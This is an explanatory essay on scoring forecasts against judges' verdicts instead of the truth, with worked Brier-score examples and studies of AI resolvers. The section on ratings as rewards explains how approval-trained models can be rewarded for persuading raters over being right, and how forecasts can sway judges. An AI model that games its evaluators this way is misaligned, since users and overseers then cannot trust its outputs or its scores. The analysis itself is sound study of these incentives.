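# When the forecasters also judge the outcome: evaluator-resolved questions and approval-trained AI

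## What a forecast is scored against and what a model is rewarded for

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets ask people to estimate the probability of future events, then score or pay them once the outcome is settled. Anyone can look up the outcome for many questions, but some questions depend on facts that stay hidden or on matters of judgment. In those cases a person, panel or crowd decides the outcome, and the organisers score the forecasts against that decision. These questions are called evaluator-resolved, and in some of them the evaluators are also forecasters. AI developers do something similar when they train a model on ratings, because the model's reward is then a prediction of how much somebody would like its answer.

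In both settings, a good score means that a person or model anticipated a verdict. How much we can learn about the truth from that score depends on where the verdict came from.

### Resolution and scoring

On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, only administrators can resolve (settle) a question. A yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous (nobody can establish what happened) or Annulled (what happened is clear, but the question didn't allow for it). Only Yes and No count towards scores. Administrators sometimes re-resolve a question after finding a mistake. For a few especially important questions, the platform appoints a Resolution Council of one or more people with authority to pick the answer that best fits the criteria. Most resolutions cause no trouble, and open disputes are also rare on prediction markets. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026)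 reports them in 0.31% of 529,408 markets.

The most familiar way of scoring a probability comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that a badly designed score would lead forecasters to study the score instead of the weather. His remedy was to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so that lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles those figures and gives a scale from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, the halved version, from 0 to 1, is simpler. On the original scale, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster with no skill who gave 30% every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42.

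Squaring the gap has a useful property. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. To see that the Brier score qualifies, suppose a forecaster thinks the outcome will be 1 with probability *v* and reports *r*. The expected loss is

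*v*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *v*)*r*² = (*r* − *v*)² + *v*(1 − *v*).

The forecaster cannot affect the last term. The term before it is zero only when *r* equals *v*, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) showed that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper, because it gave the opening weeks of a question far too much weight if the question resolved early. In the paper's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves No. A forecaster who knew this would have done best by entering 74% at the start.

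Even a proper scoring rule only gives forecasters an incentive to report *v* honestly, and *v* is the probability of whatever the organisers enter as the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery define the reward in terms of the event that "materializes", which on a forecasting platform is the resolution. The algebra is the same whether the resolution records a fact or somebody's opinion.

### When honesty about the claim costs points

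Take a claim that is true with probability 0.2. A judge will rule on it, and this judge says "true" for 90% of true claims and for 40% of false ones. The chance of a "true" verdict is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5.

A forecaster who knows all this should report 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 0.25. Reporting 0.2, the actual probability that the claim is true, raises the expected loss by (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09, to 0.34. If the organisers could score against the truth, reporting 0.2 would give the lower expected loss.

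| Report | Expected loss against the verdict | Expected loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who reports 0.5 has not lied, as long as everyone understands that the number is a forecast of the judge's verdict. A reader who takes it for the chance that the claim is true can be misled. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same confusion in betting markets, where a price can correctly predict how a contract will resolve and still systematically misstate the probability of the event.

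*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) corrects the score for the judge's mistakes, provided someone knows the judge's two error rates. The judge above misses 10% of true claims and passes 40% of false ones. After a "true" verdict from this judge, the forecaster's loss is 1.2 times the ordinary loss for a true claim, minus 0.2 times the loss for a false one. After a "false" verdict, it is 1.8 times the loss for a false claim, minus 0.8 times the loss for a true one. Averaged over the judge's mistakes, this equals the ordinary Brier loss against the truth, so 0.2 is again the best report. The obvious way to learn the error rates is to check a sample of verdicts against the facts. The method fails when the two rates add up to one, because the verdict is then unrelated to the truth.

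### When the verdict is the fact

For some questions, this gap can't exist. If people forecast who will win next year's Nobel Peace Prize, the committee's announcement settles the question, because the winner is whoever the committee chooses, even if it chooses badly.

Whether a lockdown saved lives depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody will observe, so a panel's verdict can only stand in for the truth. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, lists the effects of policies among the things no one can verify, along with people's private experiences and outcomes too distant for anyone now alive to see. Lehmann advises scoring against the truth whenever it is available. This is possible even when checking every answer would be too expensive, because proper scoring still works if organisers check only some answers, as long as every answer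 has a chance of being checked.

Question writers have to decide whether they are asking about an organisation's behaviour or about a fact that the organisation reports. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* illustrates the first with a question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the second with one about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA. Unless the author stresses otherwise, Metaculus assumes that forecasters are trying to predict the "true answer".

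*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses Ronald Dworkin's example of a lieutenant giving orders to a sergeant. If the order is to pick any five men for a patrol, whichever five the sergeant picks are the right five. If the order is to take the five most experienced, the sergeant has to use judgment and can get it wrong, even if no one ever overrules the choice. We can likewise ask whether any judge could make a mistake. The panel on the lockdown could, but the prize committee could not, at least about who won.

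Recessions are a harder case. In the United States, they are usually dated by a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the indicators the committee consults but gives no fixed rule for weighing them. Nor is the committee bound by the popular test of two consecutive quarters of falling output, which the 2001 recession would have failed. The committee has discretion, but it still treats its dates as claims about the economy that can be wrong. It states that it would change a date it found to be incorrect, although it has never done so since its creation in 1978.

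The spring of 2020 supports that reading. The committee declared in June that activity had peaked in February, but according to the Belfer Center's *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?*, everybody already knew by then, and the recession was obvious even without the data. In a shallow downturn with mixed indicators, it is less clear that there is a fact the committee could get wrong, because there is no agreed way to weight the indicators. The distinction between the state of the economy and the committee's verdict is therefore clear in obvious recessions and less so in marginal ones. It also depends on how a question is worded. "Will the committee announce a recession by December?" is about the verdict, while "Is the economy shrinking?" is about the economy, even if the same economists settle both.

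### Four relations between judge and forecaster

A verdict used in place of a fact can be wrong in several ways, only some of which are circular. A verdict is circular when it depends on the forecasts it is used to score, or on the people who made them, so a match between forecast and verdict is weak evidence about the truth.

Judge error is any difference between the verdict and the truth, whoever or whatever the judge is. A rain gauge that under-records rainfall, for example, produces judge error. Meteorologists have studied this problem. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) separates the true state of the weather, which nobody sees, from the faulty measurements used to score forecasts, and warns that noise can give the wrong forecast the best score. Sometimes researchers can measure the error directly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution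 for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them some months later. An expert then checked 100 of the resolutions by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled.

Error alone does not make a system circular. A gauge can be inaccurate, but the forecast does not affect its reading. Even the poor judge in the worked example is informative. A "true" verdict raises the probability of the claim from 0.2 to 0.36, and a "false" verdict lowers it to 0.04. A forecaster who keeps matching such a judge has learned something about both the judge's habits and the world, and anyone who knows the judge's error rates can separate the two.

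Shared population means that judges and forecasters are the same people or models, or come from the same group. If nearly everyone in a profession believes something false, forecasters from that profession might report 0.9 and a panel from it might vote "true". Each forecaster would then take a loss of 0.01, instead of the 0.81 they would have taken if the panel had resolved the question correctly. The match between forecasts and verdict is circular to the extent that forecasters and judges share their mistakes. Metaculus guards against one version of this by telling question writers not to let polls of users in the comments settle a question.

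The study by Bosse and colleagues contains a mild instance of this overlap. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was one of the forecasters, and three agents running on it resolved the questions, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as tie-breaker when they disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro had the best reported Brier score, 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The Gemini agents tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible, and left to themselves they would have annulled no questions. Errors in resolution could have affected the ranking. If a question that should have resolved "yes" was resolved "no", the loss on a forecast of 0.2 would fall from 0.64 to 0.04. If this happened on 2% of questions, the average would fall by 0.012, most of the gap between the two models. There is no sign that it did, and GPT-5 would have had to not benefit from the same errors. The questions were also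 about public events that the agents looked up afterward, which leaves less room for a shared bias than a question of pure judgment would.

Influence occurs when the forecasts or outputs being judged change the verdict. Scoring theory normally assumes this doesn't happen. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a 1956 paper by McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can affect the event. An evaluator-resolved question violates this assumption whenever the person paying is also the judge, and a published forecast can violate it regardless of who judges.

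Suppose a panel sees the forecast *r* before it votes and then says "true" with probability 0.2 + 0.6*r*. Only a forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the probability it brings about, and its expected Brier loss is 0.25. A forecast of 1 makes the panel say "true" 80% of the time and has an expected loss of just 0.20, as does a forecast of 0. The self-consistent forecast is therefore the worst one available. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are patterns of influence under which the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. In other cases, several forecasts are self-consistent. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts a bank run and readers act on the prediction, so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would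 each prove accurate. In the panel example, the forecast influences the verdict it is scored against, and the truth of the claim plays no part in the calculation.

A judge has a stake when the verdict affects what they gain or lose. This can happen in any betting market because, as *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, a wrong settlement changes who gets the money. On Manifold Markets, the creator of a market normally resolves it and may also profit from the result. Under the site's guidance, moderators give a creator who benefits heavily from an ambiguous resolution the benefit of the doubt and a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. After that, they cancel or correct the resolution and report the creator for possible fines or a ban.

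A judge's stake in the verdict is circular when it comes from the judge's own forecast. If the judge has bet on "yes", the verdict follows from that forecast, so a match between the two is very little evidence that the forecast was accurate. An outsider's bribe to say "yes" also corrupts the verdict, but it causes motivated judge error rather than circularity, because the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

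### Ratings as rewards

Language models begin as fairly literal forecasters, trained first to predict the next word of a text. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the loss used in this training is the logarithmic score, a standard proper scoring rule, with its sign flipped. Each prediction is scored against the word the writer used, whether or not the text is true.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, comes afterwards and adds a judge. People rate the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers use the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an unrated answer, usually as a single number. They then adjust the original model so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. Like a forecaster, the reward model predicts the judge's verdict, so if raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant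 right one, an accurate reward model will predict that preference. The model being trained is rewarded only for a favourable verdict, whereas a forecaster is rewarded for predicting the verdict correctly, whichever way it goes. Training can therefore favour answers that win the rater over as well as answers that are right. All four relations can occur here, since raters make mistakes, the answer they are rating can sway them, they may gain from approving it, and in some systems the rater is a copy of the model it grades.

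Sempere and Lawsen compared forecasting platforms with AI training. They distinguished what society wants from a platform, the score the platform adopts, and the reward its forecasters actually pursue, and they likened a badly chosen score to a badly specified objective for an AI. They noted that the comparison is limited because a platform offers incentives to people who already have their own aims, rather than training them from scratch.

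For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a verifiable reward, which comes from a check that does not depend on opinion, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program against a set of tests. Judge error remains, because a program can pass every test and still fail in use. But as long as the model cannot rewrite the tests, a persuasive explanation does not help a broken program pass. Nobody has a comparable check for sound advice on a difficult decision or a fair summary of a dispute, so the reward for such work still depends on someone's judgment.

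## Forecasting the verdict of an independent judge

The simplest case to analyse is one in which the judge makes no forecasts and gains nothing from the verdict. Its main attraction is that a crowd of forecasters can cover many more questions than a careful judge, who can only get through a few.

### Many forecasts, few verdicts

Michael Abramowicz, a law professor at George Washington University, imagined a system of government along these lines in his book *Predictocracy* (2008). He summarised the procedure in a series of blog posts, *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging* (2008). A group facing a decision opens a subsidised market on what one of its members would decide after hearing detailed arguments, and adopts the market's prediction as its decision. Nine times out of ten, the traders get their money back. In the remaining cases, the organisers pick a member at random, who studies the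 question and explains what they would have decided. That verdict determines the payouts.

The judge rules after the decision is made, so a foolish verdict costs some traders money but doesn't change the policy. Traders don't know who the judge will be, so they have to average over everyone who might be chosen. If two-thirds of the members would approve a project, the market should favour approval, whereas a randomly chosen member deciding alone would reject it a third of the time. Bribing the judge is also harder, because a lobby would have to persuade traders in advance that it will still pay the bribe after getting the decision it wanted.

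Peter McCluskey was less optimistic in *predictocracy part 1* (2008), a review of the book. He expected that in many cases the evaluator would effectively belong to the interest group, so the group wouldn't need to bribe them. He also thought Abramowicz had badly underestimated the subsidies needed to interest traders in small questions. In a blog post also titled *Predictocracy*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Abramowicz hadn't tested his designs with mathematical models or experiments.

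Hanson proposed futarchy, in which markets forecast how a policy would affect an agreed measure of national welfare. Abramowicz considered a case in which those markets favoured a policy but other markets predicted that people would later judge it a mistake. Abramowicz would guess that the welfare measure had left out something important. By his account, Hanson would guess that the later judges were going to overlook one of the policy's real effects. So they disagree about whether a future judge or a present-day statistic is the better proxy for the truth, which probably depends on the quality of each.

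Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, has proposed a more modest scheme. Suppose one trusted reviewer rates research papers very well but slowly. Other people forecast her ratings of 100 papers, she rates ten chosen at random, and readers rely on the forecasts for the other ninety. Because she rates ten papers instead of 100, she could spend 40 hours on each instead of four.

Choosing the papers at random gives forecasters a reason to work on all of them. If the reviewer picked the papers herself, forecasters would concentrate on the ones they expected her to pick. This incentive weakens as she checks fewer papers. If she checks one in ten, a mistake that would carry a penalty of 0.25 when checked carries an average penalty of 0.025, and the organisers have to multiply the stakes by ten to make up for it.

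### The Van Nostrand experiment

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a small trial of this approach on Foretold, an online prediction platform. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, plus a claim about the book's overall reliability. One of the ten was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's.

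Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and recorded her prior, a probability distribution over the levels of confidence she might reach after ten more hours of research. The forecasters then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of research. They could see her priors and the current average forecast, and they wrote comments explaining their reasoning. They received a base payment, plus more the further they beat the average.

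The organisers drew eight of the ten claims at random, and Van Nostrand spent six hours judging them. To avoid anchoring her, they first gave her a version of the comments without any probabilities or overall opinions. For example, one forecaster had written that the claim about Britain's legal climate seemed more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed arbitrary power and strengthened the merchants. Van Nostrand saw only the part about the history. After settling on her answers, she could read the full comments and forecasts and revise her judgments, but she made no changes.

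She then researched two of the eight claims, again chosen at random, for another three hours each. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and turned her beliefs into numbers again. The organisers found her highly consistent. This suggests there was little noise in her verdicts, but she could have made the same mistakes both times.

Nineteen of the forecasters came through a mailing list, mostly from other forecasting platforms and events connected with effective altruism. Their averaged forecasts scored about −0.5 on a version of the logarithmic score where zero is perfect, roughly what someone would get for giving 70% to an event that then happens. The other group, paid crowdworkers from the online platform Positly, scored about −4, as did Van Nostrand's own priors. That is like giving 5% to an event that then happens.

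The gap is large, but its cause is unclear. Most of the network group's improvement over the priors came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The organisers suggested that the early forecasters may have been especially good, or that averaging a few distributions helped mainly by adding uncertainty. If the second explanation is right, the group did well partly by recognising that Van Nostrand was overconfident after three minutes of thought, and they could recognise that without knowing anything about the industrial revolution.

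The comparison with the crowdworkers is weaker still. The organisers added that group after the main trial. The crowdworkers put in less effort, and nobody told them who the judge was, so they couldn't read her earlier work to learn how she thinks. The network group may also have shared some of Van Nostrand's biases, such as a distrust of conventional wisdom on certain topics. That would be a mild case of the judge and forecasters coming from the same population, even though she wasn't one of the forecasters being scored.

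Asking the network group about a claim cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the value of everyone's time. The group provided 72–73% as much information as she did per unit of cost, so it provided a bit under 90% as much per claim. It would therefore be better just to ask her, unless there are more claims than she has time for.

These estimates also treat the average of Van Nostrand's final distribution as the true answer, so no forecaster could do better than her. The organisers suggested asking forecasters for their own view as well as their prediction of hers. Someone who predicts her accurately and still disagrees with her might know something she doesn't.

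Forecasters can predict a judge's verdicts accurately and still miss what makes the judge valuable. In the organisers' example, forecasters who always predict that an investor will turn down a start-up could be right 99 times out of 100 but miss the one investment that makes most of the money.

The organisers called the project an exploration and didn't claim that any single result was robust. They planned no control group, made several decisions along the way, and doubled the payments after seeing the results because the scoring had been too harsh. Two earlier trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts poorly. The main trial makes it plausible that a motivated group can anticipate a particular researcher's conclusions, but it didn't measure how often the researcher or the group was right about history.

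### How influence weakens the score

Taking the opinions out of the comments hid the forecasts from Van Nostrand, but she still saw the evidence behind them. If the forecasters had found five arguments for a claim and overlooked two against it, she would have started from the same five. The organisers acknowledged that this could make the forecasts self-fulfilling. They considered repeating the trial on questions with known answers, without showing her the comments.

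A small model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the judge would have given a claim probability *j* if left alone, but moves a share *L* of the way towards the forecast *r*. The verdict is then

*V* = (1 − *L*)*j* + *Lr*,

and the squared penalty on the forecast is

(*r* − *V*)² = (1 − *L*)²(*r* − *j*)².

If *j* is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.8, an uninfluenced judge would impose a penalty of 0.25. At *L* = 0.8, the judge ends up at 0.7 and the penalty drops to 0.01. At *L* = 1, the judge adopts the forecast, so every forecast gets a perfect score.

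Van Nostrand gave graded answers, but many judges have to say yes or no. In that case *V* is the probability of a "yes", and the expected Brier loss has the extra term *V*(1 − *V*), which is smallest when the verdict is nearly certain. A forecaster can reduce it by pushing the judge towards certainty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analysed this kind of influence under the name "drift". Without any penalty for misreporting, and with *L* below one half, the best forecast under the Brier score is

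*j* + *L*(2*j* − 1)/(2 − 4*L*),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. Unless the judge is exactly undecided, the best forecast is more extreme than the judge's own view. Once *L* passes one half, it is always 0 or 1.

The table compares the two kinds of verdict. In the yes-or-no columns, the judge's own view is assumed to be 0.6, so an honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24 in every row.

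| Share *L* | Graded verdict: penalty for an error of 0.5 | Yes-or-no verdict: best forecast | Expected loss of that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.232 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

At *L* = 0.8, even a forecast of 0, the opposite of what the judge was inclined to believe, has an expected loss of only 0.12, half that of an honest forecast.

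Chan proposes auditing forecasters and fining them for straying from the probability that would have held without their forecast. At *L* = 0.4, an expected fine equal to the squared distance from the judge's own view brings the best forecast down from 0.8 to about 0.63. But the auditor has to know what the judge would have thought independently, which the forecast has obscured. Chan also notes that it's unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

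Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules for yes-or-no questions so that the best reports are as close as we like to self-consistent forecasts, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts can affect outcomes. They also prove that this can't be done when there are more than two possible outcomes. In the model above, the only self-consistent forecast when *L* is below 1 is the judge's own view, so a better scoring rule can recover that view but can't correct it if the judge is wrong.

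It's simpler to keep the forecasts from the judge. Organisers could also measure the forecasts' influence by appointing two judges and showing the forecasts to only one. If the crowd says 0.8, the blinded judge says 0.3 and the other judge says 0.5, the second judge appears to have moved 40% of the way from the blinded judge's answer to the crowd's. Judges also disagree for other reasons, so organisers would need to average the results over many claims. Van Nostrand's chance to revise her answers was a weaker version of this test, because she had already committed to them and had read the forecasters' evidence.

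Gooen is less worried about judges relying on forecasters. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, he argues that a judge should start from the information the forecasters have already gathered and mostly check that their forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibrated forecasters expect further research not to shift the judge's answer on average, and the research only adds noise to their scores. If they put a claim at 0.7, a judge who adds nothing will agree with them, while one who investigates might end up at 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance. The best forecast is still 0.7, but its expected squared error rises by 0.04.

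That is a good argument about the forecasters' incentives, and it could save money. But someone has to establish whether the forecasters are calibrated, and a judge who reads only what they read will miss anything those sources leave out. If the forecasters all relied on the same bad estimate of French wages, the judge would probably rely on it too. Gooen allows that evaluators may have to deal with poor calibration, and that their research may be useful for other reasons. A reasonable compromise would be for the judge to use the forecasters' evidence for most verdicts and research a random few from scratch.

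Influence can also improve a verdict. Abramowicz describes an official who leans towards one decision, sees that traders expect the other, then looks again and finds something he had missed. A trader could profit by betting on a decision just before publishing a good argument for it, but a bad argument would be just as profitable if it persuaded the official.

### AI models as resolvers

AI models can now do much of the judging, which makes it practical to resolve every question instead of a sample. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, the expert who checked the AI resolutions took 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

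Resolving a question is usually easier than forecasting it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) compares it to fact-checking, since the model has to find out whether an event has already happened. Bosse and colleagues found four mistakes in a sample of 100, from which they estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Accuracy depends heavily on the type of question. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that on questions from the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's older GPT-4o was right 89.3% of the time overall, while language models exceeded 99% on sports.

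Whether an obscure event happened is particularly hard to judge. One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got this wrong because they took a lack of search results to mean that nothing had happened. Forecasters can learn to exploit this habit. If the resolver finds the evidence for such events only half the time and otherwise answers no, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 30% chance of happening is 15%. A model trained on many such questions would learn to underestimate obscure events, and the problem wouldn't show up in its scores.

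Using several agents helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three agents each erred independently on 5% of yes-or-no questions, the majority would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If they always erred together, the majority would be wrong 5% of the time. Two of the three Gemini agents had identical prompts and disagreed on 70 questions, while the agent with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on 100 or more. The tie-breaker, Opus 4.5, saw only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents were split, so only the expert's sample could catch a mistake that all three made.

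When the forecaster runs on the same model as the resolver, it may share the resolver's tendencies without having to learn them. If both treat an empty search as a "no", the forecast will agree with the verdict even when the resolver is wrong.

There are two reasons to think this mattered little in the study. Gemini 3 Pro produced its forecasts from research that GPT-5 agents had gathered, so the two roles overlapped less than they might have. All of the forecasting models also overestimated "yes" on average, with mean forecasts between 0.37 and 0.42 when only 29% of the questions resolved that way. If a shared habit of assuming "no" had dominated the forecasts, we would expect them to be too low. A more direct test would be to have another company's model resolve all the questions, send the disagreements to a person, and see whether the ranking changes. AI judges can also favour their own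 writing, but this matters less when the resolver only has to record whether a law passed.

Gooen has suggested letting a fixed AI system settle questions of opinion too, such as whether people will consider a project a failure, by averaging its answers over 20 runs. Forecasters could give the system made-up news to see how it would rule, which would make its verdicts much easier to predict than a person's. If the forecaster were the same system, it could score well by repeating its own opinion of the project, and no public record would show whether that opinion was any good.

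## When agreement among forecasters can stand in for the truth

On some questions, nobody is better placed to judge the outcome than the forecasters themselves, so organisers can score them against one another without a separate judge. The payment rule then has to give forecasters a reason to report what they know, and not just what they expect everyone else to say.

John Maynard Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. It is a poor strategy to pick your own favourites, or even the faces most people find prettiest, because the other competitors are guessing too. In a passage quoted in Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’*, Keynes describes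 a "third degree" of reasoning, in which people try to anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

### Three forecasters and a prize for agreeing

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group. They illustrate the danger of rewarding agreement with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. All three win a prize if they give the same answer, and nothing otherwise. Someone who makes no effort says 0, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million.

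If all three give the same answer, whether 0, 100 million or 500 million, anyone who switches to a better-researched answer loses the prize. Each is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. The organisers can't tell a good equilibrium from a bad one because they don't know the answer either.

Now suppose that Anna always does the modelling. Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, though they don't need to know who, and they believe that anyone who does the work will get the same number. The only way to win is to match Anna, so 500 million is the only equilibrium left, as long as the prize is worth the effort. Karger and colleagues note that the same argument holds with a million forecasters.

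It works for a million only because the prize requires unanimity. In practice, Karger and colleagues would pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median, and one conscientious person can't move a median. If eleven of the twelve people on each team say 100 million, the median is 100 million and those eleven have no reason to change. Under the practical rule, around half of each team has to be working in good faith, and the rest have to believe that they are. Recruiting forecasters with strong track records, as Karger and colleagues recommend, is therefore important. Even then, forecasters are rewarded for reaching the same number, whether or not it is correct.

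Private information raises a similar problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language might ignore it, expecting the other team to miss it. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But on average only five of the 50 would find it, too few to move the median much, so the reply depends on them sharing the article and persuading their teammates.

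### The pull towards common opinion

Rewarding agreement gives even conscientious forecasters a reason to hold back some of what they learn. Suppose they all start from the same published estimate, *μ*. Each then does research that yields a private signal *s*, equal to the truth *θ* plus independent noise. A forecaster's best estimate of the truth is *μ* + *w*(*s* − *μ*), where *w* is the Bayesian weight on the signal. If the research and the published estimate are equally reliable, *w* is 0.5.

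The forecaster puts weight *b* on matching the average forecast *f̄* and 1 − *b* on the truth, and so chooses *f* to minimise the expected value of

(1 − *b*)(*f* − *θ*)² + *b*(*f* − *f̄*)².

The best forecast is a mixture of two expectations, both based on the forecaster's own signal:

*f* = (1 − *b*)E[*θ* | *s*] + *b*E[*f̄* | *s*].

Let *k* be the weight that everyone ends up giving their own signal, so that *f* = *μ* + *k*(*s* − *μ*). In a large crowd the noise averages out, and the average forecast is *μ* + *k*(*θ* − *μ*). A forecaster with signal *s* expects that average to be *μ* + *kw*(*s* − *μ*). Putting this into the formula for *f* gives *k* = (1 − *b*)*w* + *bkw*, and therefore

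*k* = (1 − *b*)*w*/(1 − *bw*).

With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, the weight on the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Suppose the published estimate is 100 million deaths and a forecaster's own research points to 500 million. Her honest estimate is 300 million. She expects the average forecast to be about 133 million, because the others also move their forecasts toward the published estimate, so she submits 167 million.

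| Weight on agreement, *b* | Weight on own signal, *k* | Forecast (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 233 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 167 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 119 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

Forecasters might put weight on the truth because they take pride in being right, or because the organisers might check. If the organisers check one question in five against the facts and score the rest against the average forecast, *b* is 0.8. If they paid only for the checked questions, and paid more for each, the weight on the signal would return to 0.5.

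Someone who knew *μ*, *w* and *b* could also undo the distortion and infer from an average forecast of 167 million that the average signal was 500 million. In practice nobody knows these numbers exactly, and when *b* is 1 the forecasts contain no information about the signals.

The model in Karger and colleagues' paper has the same two motives, with a weight *α* on the truth and a prize *π* for matching the average. The best forecast is

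*f* = (*α*E[*θ* | *s*] + *π*E[*f̄* | *s*])/(*α* + *π*),

so *b* is *π*/(*α* + *π*). (The formula in the paper leaves out the division, without which the weights don't add up to one.) Yet the paper concludes that forecasters will simply report their own signals. It gets this result by assuming that before doing any research, forecasters consider every possible number equally plausible. They have no shared starting point to drift back to, so *w* is 1, and *k* is then also 1 for any *b* below 1.

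That might be a fair approximation for a question nobody has thought about. It's less plausible when forecasters have all seen the same official projection, and the difference matters for how organisers should set the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that a larger prize will increase effort. When forecasters share a starting point, it can reduce effort. The noise in a forecaster's signal enters the forecast multiplied by *k*, and both penalties square it, so removing one unit of noise variance lowers her expected penalty by (*α* + *π*)*k*². With *α* = 1 and *w* = 0.5, that reduction is 0.25 when there is no prize and only about 0.14 when *π* is 4. She has less reason to do careful research because she will ignore most of what she finds. Karger and colleagues' own experiment found no such drop in effort, although its participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of top forecasters,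 not each other's.

### Agreement and common knowledge

When *b* is 1, forecasters have reason to care only about agreement. Waggoner and Chen (2014) analyse this case in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. In an output agreement mechanism, two people answer the same question separately and earn more the closer their answers are. The best-known example is an online game in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock does better to type "bird", in case the other player doesn't know much about birds.

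Waggoner and Chen prove that such a mechanism always has an equilibrium in which players give the answer that follows from their common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In the pandemic example, the forecasters' only common knowledge is the published estimate.

On numerical questions with a squared penalty, players who reason about each other one step at a time will end up at the same answer, which is 100 million in this example. The forecaster's honest estimate was 300 million. Her best guess of the others' honest estimates is 200 million. Her best guess of what they would say if they reasoned the same way is 150 million, and the next step gives 125 million. Each step, or "degree" in Keynes's terms, halves her distance from 100 million.

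When players have to choose between two answers, the same reasoning can produce a worse result. In Waggoner and Chen's example, a hidden symbol is a star with probability 0.40 and a triangle with probability 0.60. One player can always see which it is. The other sees that it is a triangle 25% of the time and otherwise can't tell. When he can't tell, a star is slightly more likely (0.40 against 0.35), so his honest answer is "star". When the well-informed player sees a triangle, there is a 58% chance that the other player is unsure and will say "star", so she says "star" to match him. He should then always say "star" too, even when he can see a triangle, so they always agree but are wrong 60% of the time.

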